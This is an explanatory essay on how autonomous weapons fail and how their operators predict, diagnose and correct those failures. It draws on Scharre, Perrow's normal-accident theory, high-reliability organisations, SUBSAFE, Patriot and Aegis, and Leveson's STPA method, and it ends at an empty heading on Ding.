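# Autonomous weapons after a failure: prediction, diagnosis and control

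## What it means to lose control of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still decide what class of target it should look for, and where and when to switch it on, but not which particular aircraft, vehicle or radar it hits. Some of these weapons defend ships and bases against missiles that arrive too fast, or in too large a number, for a crew to deal with one at a time. Others fly over enemy territory, searching for targets to attack.

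An autonomous weapon can fail like any machine, and it may then keep attacking until someone notices, works out what is wrong and stops it, or until it runs out of ammunition. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the weapon's operators did not mean to attack, and fratricide is an attack that hits their own or allied forces. When tensions between two states are high, one unintended engagement could start fighting that neither government wanted.

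This vocabulary is not fully settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The official US definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the US armed forces develop and use such weapons. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new version appears to be public.

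### Three forms of operation

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre sorts autonomous machines by what a person can do while the machine is running. He wrote the paper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and it covers safety but not law or ethics.

In semi-autonomous operation, a person must approve each attack. The American HARM missile, which homes in on enemy radars, is semi-autonomous. It steers itself after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and its seeker covers a small area, so the crew have to fire it at a radar they already know of or suspect. A person therefore chooses the target of each missile. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the chosen target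 in view.

A weapon in supervised operation attacks unless a person stops it. The Patriot air-defence system works this way in automatic mode. Once the crew have made a battery ready, it fires at whatever its software classifies as a threat.

When a weapon operates fully autonomously, no person can intervene while it acts. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into a radar it finds there. Its crew need to know only roughly where enemy radars are likely to be, and may have no way to call it back.

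One weapon can have several forms of operation. A Patriot battery, for example, can also wait for a person to approve each shot. The form of operation doesn't show how sophisticated a weapon is. A land mine is simple, yet nobody can intervene between the moment someone steps on it and the explosion.

The line between supervised and fully autonomous operation is hard to draw in practice. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as supervised if its design lets operators stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which requires enough time to intervene as well as a way to do so. Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car. A brake pedal gives an attentive passenger real control when the car is moving slowly, but only "the illusion of control" in dense traffic at highway speed.

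### Prediction and correction

According to Scharre, control over a machine that nobody supervises continuously depends on two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the machine will behave where it will be used, including the conditions in which it will fail, so that it is used only where it will behave properly. The operator must also be able to correct it if it fails anyway. The relative importance of these abilities varies by weapon. A crew that has launched a Harpy may be unable to correct it, though they can decline to launch the next one, so control depends almost entirely on prediction. A crew supervising a battery can reduce the harm from a poor prediction if they act quickly.

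Armies must be able to predict the range of things an autonomous weapon might do, including whether it might attack a civilian airport's radar or an ally's. They don't need to know the specific target in advance. They delegate that choice to a machine because they cannot foresee every situation, and a crew that knew exactly which radar would come on, and when, would have little need for a Harpy.

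A White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition doesn't include the ability to predict what the system will do. The memorandum covers prediction, if at all, through its definition of reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", since someone has to know what those conditions are.

Scharre defines a failure as any behaviour other than what the operators intended, and treats it as the same thing as a loss of effective control. A weapon can therefore fail without breaking down. One of his worries is an armed drone that patrols a disputed area during a crisis and destroys a genuine enemy radar, just as its programmers planned, while its own government is trying to avoid a war.

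Control can also be partly lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) presents a general theory in which people hold control to varying degrees and at different levels. By that reasoning, a crew may lose control of its battery while the commander above it, who can order the power to be cut, keeps control of the air defence as a whole.

### Kinds of failure

The Department of Defense lists about a dozen causes of failure, from coding errors to decoys. Most of them fit into six kinds.

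| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A part breaks or stops working | Ice blocks the sensors that measure an aircraft's speed |
| Software error | The code contains a mistake | A program mishandles a change of date |
| Unforeseen interaction | Sound parts affect one another in a way that nobody planned | Emissions from one radar produce a false missile track on another |
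| Unfamiliar environment | The machine meets conditions that its designers did not allow for | Sunlight on clouds registers in a warning satellite as a missile launch |
| Enemy deception | An opponent sends false data, breaks into the software or exploits predictable behaviour | A decoy draws the weapon's fire |
| Operator misunderstanding | The machine follows its settings, and the crew are wrong about what those are | A crew make a battery ready without realising that it is in automatic mode |

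Real failures often belong to more than one kind. Scharre recounts that the computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The error had been in the software all along but appeared only when the aircraft flew somewhere new. Such errors are numerous. Scharre cites figures of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary industrial code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines. Even at the lowest of those rates, its code would contain about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

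The kind of failure affects how far the problem spreads and what would end it. A broken part generally disables one weapon, and replacing the part fixes it. A software error is present in every copy of the weapon, including those that have worked perfectly so far. An enemy who has found a trick that works will use it again at a time of their choosing.

### From failure to correction

Response time is the time from the start of a failure until a correction takes effect. In that time, somebody has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out what it is (diagnosis), choose what to do about it (decision) and get the machine to carry it out (execution). Chin and colleagues similarly describe working control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list ways each can break down. In a command post, for example, the instruments may lag behind events or show too little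 detail, the officer in charge may freeze or stick to a plan that no longer fits, and the order to stop may go out at the wrong moment or to the wrong place.

Diagnosis is the easiest step to overlook. Suppose an automatic gun protects an airfield against drones, with one operator supervising it. Friendly drones carry transponders that answer the gun's radio challenge with a code, which changes every evening at six. One evening the gun's clock is running slow, so shortly after six its software still checks for the old code and rejects every correct answer. The gun shoots down a friendly drone. The operator sees it fall and knows within seconds that something is wrong. She remembers that this drone's transponder malfunctioned that morning, concludes that it has now failed, and radios the drone team to check the other transponders before takeoff. She leaves the gun on because she expects an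 enemy raid. Four minutes later the gun shoots down a second friendly drone, whose transponder works.

The operator detected the failure at once and acted quickly, but she corrected something that was not the cause, so the response time was still running when the second drone fell. She could have ended the danger to friendly drones in the first few seconds, without any diagnosis, by switching the gun off. She left it on because an idle gun would have left the airfield open to the raid. A crew hardly needs to know what is wrong with a weapon if halting it does no harm, but when the weapon also protects them, they need some idea of the cause before they can tell whether halting it is safer.

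Highly trained people have made this kind of mistake with machines that are not weapons. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they then misread what it was doing until they could no longer save it, and it crashed into the Atlantic. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard the explosion and felt the jolt, but Scharre notes that they and ground control still took 17 minutes to find the source of the trouble.

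### Why "unpredictable" seldom means random

Scharre considers it a misunderstanding to call complex autonomous machines unpredictable, as people often do. Such a machine may behave safely and much as its operators expect under most conditions, but nobody can verify its behaviour under all conditions, so the operators do not know where the safe behaviour ends. Unsafe behaviour need not be random either; the gun with the slow clock, for example, would reject the right code every time.

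Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, make it especially hard to find where a system stops working reliably. In one experiment that Scharre describes, networks that generally identified objects about as well as people do also labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A person looking at those patterns would have had no reason to expect these errors.

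Random failures would in some ways be easier to manage than failures that occur only under particular conditions. If a weapon misfired by pure chance once in 10,000 shots, enough test firings would give a fair estimate of the rate, and a commander could take it into account. But a weapon that never fails in the desert, and always fails in some untried combination of weather and radar traffic, can pass any number of desert tests.

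### Damage potential, complexity and coupling

Damage potential is the harm that a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops. It depends on the response time and on the weapon's explosive power, rate of attack, ammunition and range. Scharre imagines a HARM and a Harpy with the same flaw, which makes both mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. Each can make at most one wrong attack, but the Harpy has more opportunity to find a wrong target because it searches a wide area for hours, while the HARM flies for minutes and has a narrow view. A drone with the same flaw and several missiles could attack several wrong targets.

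An estimate based on a single weapon can understate the danger, because identical weapons share their flaws. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, or many identical weapons, at once. Human crews make mistakes too, but Scharre points out that thousands of people across a battlefield are very unlikely to all make the same one.

Whether anyone can respond in time also depends on two properties central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. For example, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. A system has tight coupling when one event leads to the next so quickly or rigidly that people have little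 chance to intervene, as with cars travelling nose to tail at highway speed.

Complexity makes a failure harder to foresee and slower to diagnose, while tight coupling shortens the time in which a diagnosis would be useful. A system can have one without the other. In a research laboratory, for example, unexpected things may happen often, but people still have time to work out what went wrong.

### Three views of the danger

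People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how dangerous autonomous weapons are. One view, which follows Perrow, is that serious failures are inevitable in the long run and will happen too fast for the people who are supposed to stop them. Scharre comes close to this view when he writes that testing and training can reduce the risk of accidents but never eliminate it.

Others hold that disciplined organisations and sound engineering can keep failures rare and contain those that happen. The American directive is based on this view. It requires realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions off, and a demonstration before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It aims for an acceptable level of risk and expressly rejects the lowest possible level, which a force could reach only by never attacking.

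The third view is that machines must act faster than people can and may err less often. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, acknowledges that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told the outlet that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

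Much of the dispute is about facts. Can testing identify the conditions in which a weapon will fail before an enemy discovers them or an accident reveals them? Do crews understand a failure while it is happening, and how well do people supervise a machine that nearly always works? How much harm is done before even a quick correction takes effect? A run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that watches a system while it operates and restricts or stops it when it crosses a limit, might act sooner than a person if its designers can specify the right limit. Once a weapon has stopped, engineers have to find and remove the cause before anyone uses the weapon again, and it is uncertain how often they can. Unlike the other two views, the third also requires a comparison with how often human crews attack the wrong target when doing the same job at the same speed.

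## The view that serious failures are inevitable and will outrun their operators

Charles Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it follows from the make-up of a system, however rarely it happens. His encyclopedia entry summarizing the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, lists weapon systems among the technologies prone to such accidents, along with nuclear plants, aircraft and banks. He came to believe that for the most dangerous of these technologies "just trying harder was not going to be sufficient to prevent catastrophes".

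### Why foresight and repair both fail

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures leave things out and operators misjudge. Engineers therefore add spare parts, buffers and alarms, which work well against one failure at a time. The danger comes from two or more failures, often small, that happen together and affect each other in ways nobody planned for.

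Designers cannot check every such combination because there are too many. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failed parts and 161,700 sets of three. With 1,000 parts, there are more than 166 million sets of three. Most are presumably harmless, which makes it harder to pick out the few that are not. The danger also depends on how the parts are connected. An assembly line has many parts, but a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Unexpected combinations are likely in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, because the stages are linked.

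Tight coupling then takes away the chance to recover. Perrow thinks both properties are necessary, because when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, people do not understand what is happening and have no time to find out. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can see what has broken even when they cannot stop the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

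In Perrow's view, better command arrangements do not easily solve this. Fast events need a central authority that sees the whole system and can give one order to all of it, but odd combinations of small faults need judgement by people close to the machinery, who alone are likely to understand them. In an air-defence network, for instance, headquarters might be able to stop every battery firing at once but see only symbols on a map, while the crew that noticed a strange radar return could stop only its own launcher.

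More safeguards may not help either, because each is another part that can fail or affect the rest. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. Backups can also share a weakness. Scharre recounts that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed rose above 40 feet and knocked out 12 of the 13. The generators failed to prevent the meltdown but did not cause it, so the case doesn't show that redundancy usually backfires. A skydiver is safer with a reserve parachute. Whether a backup helps depends on how independent it is and how much confusion it adds.

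### Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when moisture from a leak stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept heating the core, so it still needed cooling. Emergency pumps started automatically. The pressure then fell, and 13 seconds into the accident the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

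By then the plant had two faults its operators did not know about. Closed valves were blocking emergency water to the steam generators, and the reactor's cooling water was escaping through the relief valve. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights for the closed valves, and the operators missed the other. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, control-room instruments indicated that the relief valve had closed, but its light showed only that the power holding it open had gone off. About 100 alarms sounded within minutes.

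Someone found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them, but the relief valve kept leaking. Steam forming inside the reactor pushed water into the tank where the crew measured the level, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The crew had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they cut back the pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 2 hours and 20 minutes, someone closed a backup valve and ended the leak, which Perrow credits to the insight of someone who had just arrived. More than half of the core melted. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

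People still disagree about whether the accident was bound to happen. Perrow wrote a paper on the plant's organisation for the official inquiry and also published an article, *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981). He stresses that four failures came together, that the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone, and that the crew did what they had learned to do. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put more weight on poor preparation, finding that deficient training and wrong decisions had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

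Some of the details support the commission. Water had leaked into the same controls at least twice before. The pipe behind the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the reading because that pipe usually ran hot. Perrow himself writes that the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He maintains that an accident would have happened eventually even if the company had tried hard, but one accident at a badly prepared plant cannot establish that.

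Three Mile Island is better evidence about diagnosis than about speed. Automatic systems handled most of the first 13 seconds correctly. The core overheated much later, and the operators could have saved it by closing one valve early enough. A weapon's crew at war will rarely have two hours to work out what is wrong. But the operators had no way to switch off the decay heat, whereas a crew can often shut off a gun without diagnosing the fault, if they can do without its protection.

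### From nuclear alarms to autonomous weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory against the accidents and near misses of American nuclear forces. High-reliability theory holds that good organisation can make even very hazardous operations safe, and Sagan found it inadequate. According to Perrow, Sagan also showed that the interests of the groups involved made training ineffective and often kept the organisations from learning from accidents. For example, a unit may not report its own mistake for fear of blame, so other units may never hear of it.

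Scharre recounts two false alarms of the kind that worried Sagan. In 1979 a training tape left in a computer at the North American air-defence command at first led officers to believe a Soviet attack was under way. The following year a faulty chip produced a warning of 2,200 missiles, and the national security adviser was about to tell the president when the command realised its error. But the 1979 alarm also supports the opposite view, because the backup worked. Officers dismissed the alarm because separate early-warning radars showed no missiles. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon by accident, but the near misses alone don't show how much of that is due to good safeguards and how much to luck.

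John Borrie, of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), applied the theory to autonomous weapons in a 2014 talk. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, also credits him with UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The UNIDIR paper states, "Accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems."

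Part of the argument is that seeking military advantage can make a weapon harder to predict and correct, even in a force that takes safety seriously. A commander who needs surprise may order radio silence, and then nobody can watch the weapon or call it off. The same commander may not want the weapon to behave too predictably, since an enemy could learn to counter it. UNIDIR adds that operators of a machine that learns from examples do not fully understand what it has learned, and that handing control to machines can leave operators less able to fix a small fault before it becomes a large one.

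Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, extends the reasoning to AI in general. He adds that the owners of an opaque AI system may not know what a near miss would look like, so they may get few warnings before a serious failure. He concludes that "the error always gets through", but he allows two exceptions. When software advises a court on sentences, people act on its output slowly and have time to spot mistakes. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the machines to be safe and has some reason to share lessons. Maas thinks neither exception applies on a battlefield. He considers it plausible that many AI systems are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants, but he reasons from their features and does not compare accident rates.

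### What an enemy and a shared flaw add

In war, as Scharre points out, an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. A failure that would rarely happen by chance can therefore become common. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target only when two unusual radar signals arrive together, which would happen by chance once in ten years. An enemy who discovers this can cause the error every day by sending both signals.

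Rival autonomous weapons may also trigger each other unexpectedly, because neither side will show the other its software beforehand. Scharre compares this to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators responded by introducing automatic halts in trading when prices fall too fast, but war has no regulator that could impose a similar halt.

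A flaw shared by identical weapons can also make the worst day far worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose an army operates 1,000 weapons of one type, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and a day with more than five failures happens about once every four or five years. If instead every failure comes from one shared flaw, triggered by a condition that occurs on one day in 1,000, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 weapons fail on the same day. Scharre warns that this could mean "mass fratricide". He wants armed forces to assess the combined damage potential of all the weapons of a type operating at once.

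That example is an extreme case. Weapons with the same software fail together only if they meet the same condition, as the eight F-22s did when they crossed the date line, so weapons spread across different terrain might not. But an enemy could create the condition in many places at once, perhaps by broadcasting the same false signal, which makes a shared flaw much more dangerous. Human crews have some protection against this, because they would probably suspect a trick if a voice on the radio ordered them to attack their own side. Maas suggests using a variety of AI designs so that one error cannot affect them all, although an army would then have to test and maintain each design separately.

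### Approving every attack, or prohibiting some weapons

Scharre quotes Perrow's view that people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". Scharre mostly favours redesign. He wants a person to approve each attack wherever possible, because the pause between attacks loosens the coupling. He compares this person to a circuit breaker, since one wrong attack may still happen but does not lead straight to the next. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, works this way. Its software marks the sky around friendly aircraft as off limits, and a person still verifies each target before the system fires. Scharre accepts that some missile attacks come too fast for this and require supervised weapons.

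Human approval does not reliably prevent the first wrong attack. Perrow describes how two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, after the pilots had flown past to look at them. UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines would be enough to prevent lethal accidents, because operators tend to accept what a machine proposes and can lose track of what it is doing. Maas warns that the operator may end up mainly taking the blame. Scharre's case is stronger for later wrong attacks, because a crew that has seen one has a reason to refuse to approve another.

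The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons because their effects are unpredictable. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a force may not use a weapon whose effects it cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require. This argument doesn't depend on Perrow's theory. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged the states discussing these weapons in Geneva to keep such a prohibition in their draft text, along with requirements for predictability, reliability and realistic testing.

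The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This restriction makes the outcome easier to predict, because a tank will still be a military object when the weapon arrives, while a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. In 2016, UNIDIR had raised the broader possibility of a prohibition or moratorium on all autonomous weapons, which would leave it to those who wanted the weapons to show that they were safe.

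How much the ICRC's rule would prohibit depends on how literally one takes Perrow. If nobody can foresee how a complex weapon will behave, nobody can anticipate its effects, and the rule would prohibit nearly every sophisticated autonomous weapon. But a force can sometimes limit a failure it cannot foresee in detail, by giving the weapon little ammunition, a short flight and an empty stretch of sea to search. If such restrictions count as anticipating and limiting the effects, the rule would allow many more weapons.

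### What "inevitable" leaves open

The claim that an accident is inevitable given enough time is nearly a truism about probability. Suppose each encounter with a friendly aircraft carries the same independent chance *p* of a wrong attack. The chance of at least one wrong attack in *n* encounters is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any *p* above zero, this approaches certainty as *n* grows, and a commander needs to know how quickly.

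Scharre points out that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which can sound safe, would mean about 100 wrong attacks over a million encounters. At a rate of 1 in a billion, a million encounters would bring a 0.1 percent chance of a single wrong attack, and one would become more likely than not after about 700 million encounters. Accidents are "inevitable" with either weapon, but only the one with the higher failure rate is a serious danger to its own side.

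Perrow's theory does not give a value for *p*, and Scharre accepts that nobody can estimate it with much confidence for complex systems. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Human crews also make fatal errors at some rate, so inevitable failures alone do not show that an autonomous weapon is the worse choice.

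The theory is also hard to falsify. If years pass without an accident, its supporters can say that one has not happened yet. An accident in which investigators find gross mistakes does not count against the theory either, because Perrow counts only accidents that arise from the system itself. He excludes the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters on these grounds and calls both clearly avoidable.

Those who apply Perrow's theory to weapons are less strict than he is about what counts as a normal accident. Scharre and Maas both treat Challenger as one, and UNIDIR uses Chernobyl to show that failures occur despite careful design and training. If Perrow is right about these disasters, some of the evidence his followers cite points to bad management, which armed forces could in principle correct.

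The theory does have one testable consequence, that complex and tightly coupled plants should have more accidents than simpler, more loosely coupled ones. Perrow mentions research by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in chemical plants and supported this prediction. But he also reports that, surprisingly, the failures stayed isolated when many computers mishandled the date change at the start of 2000. Extensive repairs beforehand had helped, but he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

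Weapons may also be less tightly coupled than the pessimists assume. UNIDIR considers it likely that autonomous weapons will be both highly complex and very tightly coupled, but some designs will be less so than others. A Harpy that dives into the wrong radar destroys itself, so it cannot attack again. A battery in automatic mode can fire again within seconds, which makes it much closer to the tightly coupled systems Perrow described. Coupling is also partly a matter of choice. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes, and an army could likewise slow a battery's rate of fire or keep friendly aircraft to fixed corridors.

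A shared flaw would be dangerous even if none of these weapons were tightly coupled. A thousand drones with the same error can all fail without any failure spreading from one to another. So even if Perrow's theory does not fit autonomous weapons, Scharre's warning about mass fratricide still needs an answer.

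## The view that discipline and engineering can keep failures rare and contained

Some organisations run complicated, dangerous machinery for years with very few serious accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such accidents are normal. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control to learn how they manage this. High-reliability theory grew out of that work. Roberts proposed a rough test under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

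### Carriers and control rooms

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on an aircraft carrier at sea. Jets take off and land in quick succession on a deck crowded with fuel, bombs and sailors, many of whom are about 20 years old and due to move to another post within a few years. As an aircraft comes in, the people responsible for landing it talk constantly over several channels and confirm each other's settings, such as those of the gear that will stop it. Experienced sailors hardly follow the words but listen for anything out of place.

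On an aircraft carrier, any sailor who sees a danger must stop flight operations at once, without asking permission, and nobody punishes a false alarm. The political scientists Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe a seaman on the Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day his officers commended him at a ceremony on deck.

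La Porte and Paula Consolini found that air traffic controllers change how they work as traffic builds up. They follow supervisors and written procedures in quiet periods. When traffic is heavy, skill counts for more than rank, and colleagues gather behind an overloaded controller to look for conflicts the controller may have missed. Everyone also has a rehearsed role for emergencies. Perrow had objected that dangerous systems need central and local control at the same time. These controllers alternate between the two, which works because they have practised switching.

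A missile battery could copy some of the carrier's methods, for example by giving its most junior operator standing authority to halt fire. But a needless halt on a carrier wastes fuel and time, while one during a raid may get people killed, so a commander would find it harder to promise that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. The carrier's methods also depend on many people being close enough to the work to notice something odd, and an autonomous weapon removes some of those people.

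The Berkeley group looked for what organisations with good records had in common, which does not show whether less successful organisations did the same things. Naval aviation also took decades to become safe. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954, compared with a few dozen a year by the 1990s. Angled flight decks, better landing aids, standard procedures and a smaller fleet all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the habits the researchers admired.

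### The submarine safety programme

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, has the best military record. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound during its last stay in the shipyard, and 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been defective.

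The Navy set up SUBSAFE within months. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out of the hull and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Builders must produce records of materials, inspections and tests for each part, and an experienced engineer's assurance cannot replace them. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot certify the boat alone, because separate technical and safety authorities must agree. Auditors check both the shipyards and the Navy offices that oversee them.

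Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and that 454 people died. In the more than 60 years since SUBSAFE began, the Navy has lost one submarine, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had never received SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 21. That comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, since most of the 16 were small boats of designs dating from around the First World War. But even at the slower rate between 1945 and 1963, when three boats sank, the Navy would have lost about ten.

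The audits did not catch everything. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. No boat sank as a result, perhaps because the designers had left a wide margin of safety.

Engineers cannot calculate a safety margin for a weapon's software as they can for steel. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, is also meant to prevent a single, well-understood danger, which inspectors can look for in individual parts. An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong aircraft even when every part is sound.

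### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, offer a closer comparison. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, found the two systems' functions very similar. With either system, people can identify each radar track themselves or leave this to the software, and they can have the system wait for approval of each shot or fire unless someone halts it. The Army and Navy, however, operated the two systems very differently.

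Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues conclude that all this taught operators to react fast and trust the machine. In some of the 2003 accidents, the system required human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a track the software had misidentified.

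The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder may malfunction, and advises sending other aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer. But it also tells crews to assume that the contact is hostile if time is short and no correct reply arrives, even though faulty equipment could be the reason.

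The commander's role also differs between Aegis and Patriot. In his later book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how an Aegis captain and crew prepare rules in advance for what the system may do by itself against each kind of threat. The captain can therefore exercise judgement before a fight, when there is time to debate and test the rules. The ship also has a physical key that blocks firing. In a Patriot battery, the officer at the console is often a lieutenant, and the battalion commander is elsewhere.

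The Navy's way is not necessarily safer. In 2003 Army crews accepted wrong information from their Patriot systems and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290, after its crew misread the system, which had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. Three shootdowns are too few to compare rates, particularly as Patriot faces more ballistic missiles and its crews have less time. The Army and Navy's different practices do show that a service can choose how far its people defer to a machine, since their equipment was much the same.

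### Leveson's safety constraints

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that making a system's parts and people reliable does not make the system safe, though much of this debate assumes it does. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, a rule about what the system must never do. She often cites the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software registered the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensor and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had enforced the constraint that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground.

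Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then work out when each command in the diagram would be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons someone or something might give a command in those circumstances.

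In the example of the airfield gun with the slow clock, the losses to prevent are the destruction of a friendly drone and a successful enemy raid. The base commander directs the operator, the operator supervises the software, and the software controls the gun. The table applies STPA's four questions for every command to just one, the software's order to open fire.

| Question | Dangerous case | Constraint that follows |
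|---|---|---|
| When would giving the order be dangerous? | A friendly drone answers with the right code and the software rejects it | The gun must not fire on the strength of a rejected code until it has checked its clock |
| When would failing to give it be dangerous? | An enemy drone has copied a valid code | The software must alert the operator to any drone that answers correctly but flies an attack path |
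| When would the order come too early or too late? | A friendly aircraft crosses the line of fire after the software has chosen its target | The software must check the line of fire again just before each burst |
| When would firing stop too soon or last too long? | The gun goes on firing after the target has fallen, and shells land on the base | The gun must cease fire when it loses the target or when the operator orders it to stop |

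To explain the rejected code, analysts would then ask how the gun's clock could have been wrong. The gun might have missed a time signal, or a technician might have set the clock by hand. They would also notice that the operator's screen reports a rejected code without giving the reason, which led her to blame the drone's transponder. The designers could make the gun check its clock against an outside source shortly before each code change and show the operator any difference.

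Perrow's argument depends on faults combining in too many ways for anyone to check. Analysts using STPA avoid some of that work by starting with a few dangerous outcomes and reasoning back to their causes, so they can ignore combinations that lead to none of those outcomes. Leveson reports that engineers used the method to look for ways the American missile defence system might launch an interceptor by accident, and found so many that the government delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended.

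STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is, and analysts can still miss some. Constraints may also conflict. Making a gun hold fire while it checks its clock prevents a clock error from causing it to shoot down a friendly drone, but it may let an enemy through. A rule against attacking civilians does little good if the weapon's sensors cannot recognise them.

### Ding's case against the buying process

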